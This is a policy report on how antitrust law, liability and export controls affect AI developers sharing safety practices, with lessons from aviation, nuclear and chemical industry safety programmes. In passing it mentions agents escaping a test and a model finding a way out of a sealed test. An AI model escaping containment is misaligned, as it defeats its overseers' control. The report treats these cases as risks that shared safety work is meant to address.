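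The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another objected to letting officials trade competition for safety at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and officials could go on to trade competition for other social aims. The panel was small and anonymous, and the Chamber is a business lobby. However, Khan and Kanter, who are critics of big business, reached much the same conclusion about exemptions.

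### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, other executives' public support as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as confirmation. It cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

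Its weak point is whether there was an agreement. Companies don't break Section 1 merely by acting alike, and praising a rival's essay isn't obviously a promise to do anything. The work on safety that Lehane described could mean exchanging test methods. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused some training and its work on a new model after the July break-in, but a company may do that on its own.

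Even so, the case may discourage cooperation. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was risky, so a cautious lawyer may now advise developers against raising such issues in public. Clear official guidance is therefore more valuable.

### The exemption in the defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would protect a warning that agents had escaped from a test, but it doesn't appear to cover an agreement to delay the next model.

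Reports conflict on what happened to the proposed AI antitrust exemption. Claims Journal, citing an unnamed source, wrote on 15 September that it had been added to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, which leaves open whether it was still in the bill.

The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. In early December 2026, the exemption was not law, and there was no public confirmation that the final text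 would include it. The agencies had not announced an updated statement on AI either.

If the exemption fails, its supporters will have to try again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. The White House Accord can't replace the exemption, because a voluntary accord doesn't change the Sherman Act.

### Agreements to pause

The hardest legal case is an agreement to stop work on a dangerous model. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme, *coordinated pausing*, in 2023. If a test showed that one developer's new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, that developer would stop training it and any similar models. The other developers would hear about the result and pause similar work too. Researchers would then investigate and add safeguards, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

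Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High: a court may condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells everyone to pause when a model fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
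| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The auditor version is easier to defend because an outsider applies objective tests. But one company's failure still stops another company's work, which resembles a limit on output. Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, check on each other and punish defectors, but these features also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. The voluntary version is legally safe, but a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival.

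Keeping a promise in OpenAI's charter could breach competition law. The company has pledged that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the result could be an agreement to limit output.

To reduce the risk, Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the 1993 act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also copy the 2015 cybersecurity exemption. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would similarly exempt any exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk", while a separate provision would let the authorities seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

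Regulators could act faster by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson, who is sceptical of an exemption, opposed the withdrawal. The old guidelines had "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market, or for research efforts with at least three independent rivals. Those limits would probably exclude the leading AI developers, so new guidelines would need different limits to cover them. The two regulators have since opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work.

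Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary industry agreements that support national defence. Companies that take part get a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 could help developers exchange threat information, but it looks less promising for a slowdown while Trump is president, since he dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as "a hoax" two days after Amodei's essay.

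Critics doubt that companies should have this power. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. It notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

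The objection that a coordinated pause protects incumbents is strong, because if every developer pauses for six months, the leader keeps its lead and its customers. If only the leaders pause, others can catch up, and they may be less careful. A law that publicly sets the thresholds for pausing would deal with the antitrust problem and much of the complaint about self-regulation, though companies would still lobby over the details. These concerns are not a good argument against telling a rival about a jailbreak, because doing so doesn't delay anyone's development.

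### Where the legal risk begins

The scale below rates the nine practices. The ratings are judgements based on the analyses by Felstead and Mondaq, because courts have had little chance to rule on AI safety work.

| What competitors do together | Practices mainly involved | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange threat indicators, jailbreaks and software flaws | Information security, red teaming, incident reporting | Low: closest to the 2014 statement |
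| Exchange written procedures | Risk assessment, segregation of duties, background checks | Low, if they leave out pay and business plans |
| Do safety research together, or test each other's released models | Alignment techniques, evaluations, red teaming | Low to moderate: the 1993 act may help |
| Write common test standards or certify auditors | Evaluations, third-party audits | Moderate: a costly standard can shut out small rivals |
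| Exchange results from unreleased models | Evaluations, incident reporting | Moderate to high: results can reveal future products |
| Agree on a danger threshold at which everyone stops | Risk assessment, evaluations | High |
| Agree on release dates or limits on training | None of the nine | Very high |

The competition-law risk becomes noticeable when developers adopt common standards, and serious when they reveal their future plans or give up their freedom to decide. Five developers could write one test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, run it separately and each decide what to do about the score. If they used the same test but promised that nobody would release a model until all five had passed, they would have agreed to limit output.

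Results from unreleased models are harder to classify because they can combine safety information with commercial plans. If a developer warns a competitor that the model it is launching in March found a way out of a sealed test, the warning helps the competitor's safety team but also gives its sales team the launch date. Mondaq advises companies to define each project narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. In this example, that means leaving out the launch date and sending the warning only to safety staff.

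Antitrust law therefore explains very little of why developers don't share more about segregation of duties or staff vetting. It also didn't prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's public models in 2025, though Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept the companies from including unreleased models.

### Liability for practices designed together

The 2024 table also raises a concern about shared liability for practices that companies develop together. A company rarely becomes liable for a rival's product just by sending the rival a useful document. The risk grows when companies jointly control a danger or invite others to rely on their standards.

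Two older American cases show how this can happen. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), children injured by blasting caps sued six manufacturers, nearly the whole industry, and their trade association. Many couldn't tell which company had made the cap that hurt them. The judge let the claims proceed because the companies might have controlled the risk together through shared safety practices. He thought this could be fair in an industry of five or ten producers but not in one with countless small ones. Frontier AI has about five or ten developers, but later courts have rarely followed him, and server logs will often show which AI model caused a harm.

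In the second case, *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man contracted HIV from a transfusion. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the association, which set standards for blood banks and hadn't recommended an available screening test. Someone harmed by a model that had passed a weak test might bring a similar claim against the planned standards authority.

Companies can agree by contract how to divide any damages between themselves, but the contract doesn't bind the victim. Suppose two developers build a faulty filter together and a court holds both fully liable for $100 million. In many states, the victim can collect the whole sum from the richer company, which then has to recover the other's share. If the other company has gone bankrupt, the richer one may recover nothing.

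Liability can also encourage developers to adopt shared practices. Courts often treat an industry's normal precautions as evidence of reasonable care, so a company that ignored a well-known test would find it harder to defend itself. Worry about legal risk is therefore reasonable for tools that companies build together, but excessive for most exchanges of methods.

### Sharing with developers abroad

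An American developer that wants to help Mistral or DeepSeek also has to consider export controls, which can cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Sending a controlled file abroad is an export, and showing it to a foreign citizen in a California office can count as one too, unless that person is a permanent resident or has certain other kinds of protected status.

Export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can read. A company can therefore publish a general safety method that DeepSeek can read, even though it might need a licence to send DeepSeek a more detailed, unpublished version. This favours open publication of harmless methods, but it doesn't help developers share the answer key to a biological-weapons test, which may contain controlled knowledge and would be dangerous to publish.

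American rules on hacking tools make some allowance for reporting software flaws and responding to cyber incidents, so a warning about a flaw is easier to send abroad than a tool that exploits it. Sanctions or other restrictions on a particular recipient may still apply.

Governments can restrict access to a model at short notice. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A foreign partner halfway through testing one of those models might have had to stop. Developers that plan tests across borders could agree in advance which results they may still exchange if this happens, and ask a government institute in each country to run the most sensitive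 tests.

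## Did sharing safety practices make other dangerous industries safer?

Frontier AI developers have had a formal agreement to exchange safety information only since March 2025, too short a time to show whether it prevents disasters. Airlines, nuclear power plants and chemical companies have shared safety practices for decades. Their records suggest that sharing can help, but the most carefully measured programme, in the chemical industry, had mixed results.

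### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but nobody had a way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

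The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. The FAA concluded that people would report more freely if the regulator didn't receive the reports, so it asked NASA to receive them instead.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles reports of aviation safety problems. Suppose a pilot misreads a runway sign. She describes the mistake and puts her name on a detachable strip. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof that she reported, removes anything that could identify her and destroys the original. If the sign is confusing, NASA can alert the airport. It can't order anyone to fix the problem, but in 2023 one of its alerts led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X on pavement that aircraft shouldn't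 use.

The pilot also gets some legal protection. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use her report to punish her. The agency will also waive fines and licence suspensions if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case doesn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years.
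- She sent the report within 10 days.

The FAA can still record the violation and investigate anything it learns from another source. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached, so nobody can use the system to hide a crash.

People evidently trust the arrangement, since reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports.

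A newer programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from airlines, including flight recordings and internal safety reports. A non-profit organisation combines the data, so an airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing a named competitor's records. Pooling also reveals rare problems. If 20 airlines each have five unusually steep approaches to the same airport in a year, each airline may miss the pattern, but it is easy to see when all 100 approaches are in one dataset.

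Major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold, so the accident rate per flight fell by roughly 97 or 98%. The accident and flight figures come from *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which looked to other industries for lessons.

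Sharing can't explain all of the improvement in safety. NASA's system began in 1976, more than halfway through this period. Jets also replaced propeller aircraft, radar and training improved, and regulators began to require cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Every American pilot could use the reporting system, so researchers can't compare them with a similar group that lacked it. The number of reports doesn't show whether the system made flying safer, because a rise could mean either more near misses or more trust in the system. The two flights of 1974 are better evidence, because the first crew had exactly the information the second needed.

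### Graded inspections in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry. He found that the companies had mostly kept to themselves before the accident.

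The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the site. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant, and the visiting inspectors took ideas back to their own companies.

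INPO also graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost the plants' owners money, because they insured one another through a mutual company that could see the grades and charged higher premiums for badly rated sites. The insurer would probably have considered ending the cover of any owner that left INPO.

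The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how forceful this system could be. From December 1984, inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO wasn't satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The pressure worked, but it took more than three years and needed a regulator that could close the plant.

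The industry's performance improved a great deal. Slides published by the think tank CSIS compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one in about 2011. Output rose from 63% of capacity to 91%, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell by five-sixths.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every company belonged to it, the regulator became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Higher output suggests good maintenance but doesn't measure safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and for taking money from the industry it judges. Even so, INPO had a specific way of finding bad plants and making their managers improve them, and Peach Bottom is a documented case.

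### Voluntary codes in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The American chemical manufacturers' association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

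The codes were loose, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how, and by how much, so it might comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had never done so.

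King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used government records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the normal level for its size and type.

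Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership can hide poor performance, because a poor performer that joins looks much like everyone else.

Members also improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. Both groups made progress, and the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions nearly halved over the decade. But Responsible Care doesn't seem to have made its members improve faster.

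The evidence that membership slowed companies' progress on emissions is weaker. Members did significantly worse in the main comparison, which measured emissions relative to similar plants. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look worse. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit for emissions than that it did harm.

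A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also found harm. It used data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found a very different effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

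Members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12), but more dangerous companies may have been more likely to join. To account for this, the researchers looked for something that affected whether a company joined but not how many accidents it had. They chose the share of its toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to reduce these pollutants, so a company with a high share had to do little extra if it joined.

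The 69% figure is probably too high. It implies that members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without Responsible Care, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The whole sample contained only 304 accidents, and the result was significant only at the 10% level, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a substantial cut of roughly 30%.

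The programme could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion costs a company money through lawsuits, repairs and insurance, and managers can often make one less likely by paying more attention. Cutting pollution tends to require expensive equipment, and some of the pollutants had no legal limit. Sharing therefore seems to have worked better where companies already had a reason to act on what they learned.

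The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added compulsory security measures with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no clear average effect on emissions either. An outside check may achieve little if it mainly covers whether a company has the right procedures and a poor result has few consequences.

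### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The three industries differed in ways that help explain their results:

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2002 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for poor performance | Fines and lost licences, with relief for honest reports | Bad grades, higher premiums, lost jobs | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | None under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement or the White House Accord |
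| A neutral body | NASA | INPO, though the industry pays for it | None | Auditors that each company chooses |
| A shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| A regulator behind the scheme | Yes | Yes, with power to close plants | Yes, but with gaps | Some state and European laws |
| Commercial value of what companies share | Usually low | Low | Sometimes high | Often high |

Penalties seem to matter most. Aviation protects people who report mistakes, but it still punishes deliberate violations. AI developers could likewise protect an engineer who reports a near miss and penalise a company that ignores it, but they currently have few such protections or penalties. Despite its failing safety grade, xAI signed the White House Accord on the same terms as Anthropic, so customers can learn as little about a developer's safety from its signature as they could about a company's safety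 from its membership of Responsible Care.

INPO's grades show that penalties don't have to be public. Outsiders never saw the grades, but the people who could put pressure on a plant's managers did. Nine chief executives would be even easier to bring together than 26, though their lawyers would have to keep them from discussing release dates.

*A neutral body* is harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear power. INPO borrowed inspectors from other power companies, so an AI version would have competitors' engineers inspecting each developer. The Deepwater Horizon commission faced the same problem when it proposed a similar body for oil companies, which feared exposing trade secrets and use more varied technology than nuclear plants. AI developers would probably have to rely on independent evaluators such as METR, and pay them well. INPO matched the industry's salaries and had a budget of $99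 million in 2010, or just under $1 million per reactor.

The commission also insisted that the oil industry's safety body be separate from the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter rules. The same reasoning applies to any AI standards body whose members also want it to lobby for them in Washington.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to help weak competitors, but it can also tempt them to improve the industry's image instead of its conduct. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies less after the industry set up its self-regulation program. Members gained some protection from each other's accidents during years when their emissions weren't falling any faster.

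AI developers only partly share a reputation. A disaster at one could bring strict laws for all, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several together. But customers can tell the companies apart, and a developer known for safety may win business when a competitor has an accident. Nuclear plants had much less to gain from each other's problems, because regulation limited competition between them.

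*A regulator* can make a voluntary scheme more credible, and its absence can lead to serious harm. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Power companies avoided regulation of coal ash by promising to manage it themselves, but in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

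The White House Accord has no such backing, and California's fines are small for a large developer. The US government has less targeted tools, such as export controls, but nobody has linked their use to a developer's safety record, whereas INPO's findings led to the closure of Peach Bottom.

The biggest difference between AI and other dangerous industries may be the commercial value of safety knowledge. A developer that explains how it made its agents reliable may lose customers, whereas a pilot who reports a confusing sign gives other airlines no commercial advantage. King and Lenox point out that a large company may still share valuable technology with a weaker one if it gains more from a safer industry than from keeping the technology secret.

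Suppose a technique earns its inventor $50 million a year while no competitor has it, and a disaster at a competitor would cost the inventor $2 billion through new restrictions and lost trust. The inventor would gain financially from sharing the technique only if doing so cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points, the point at which the expected savings equal the lost $50 million. A mutual insurer like the nuclear industry's would make sharing more attractive, because the inventor would also have to help pay for its competitors' accidents.
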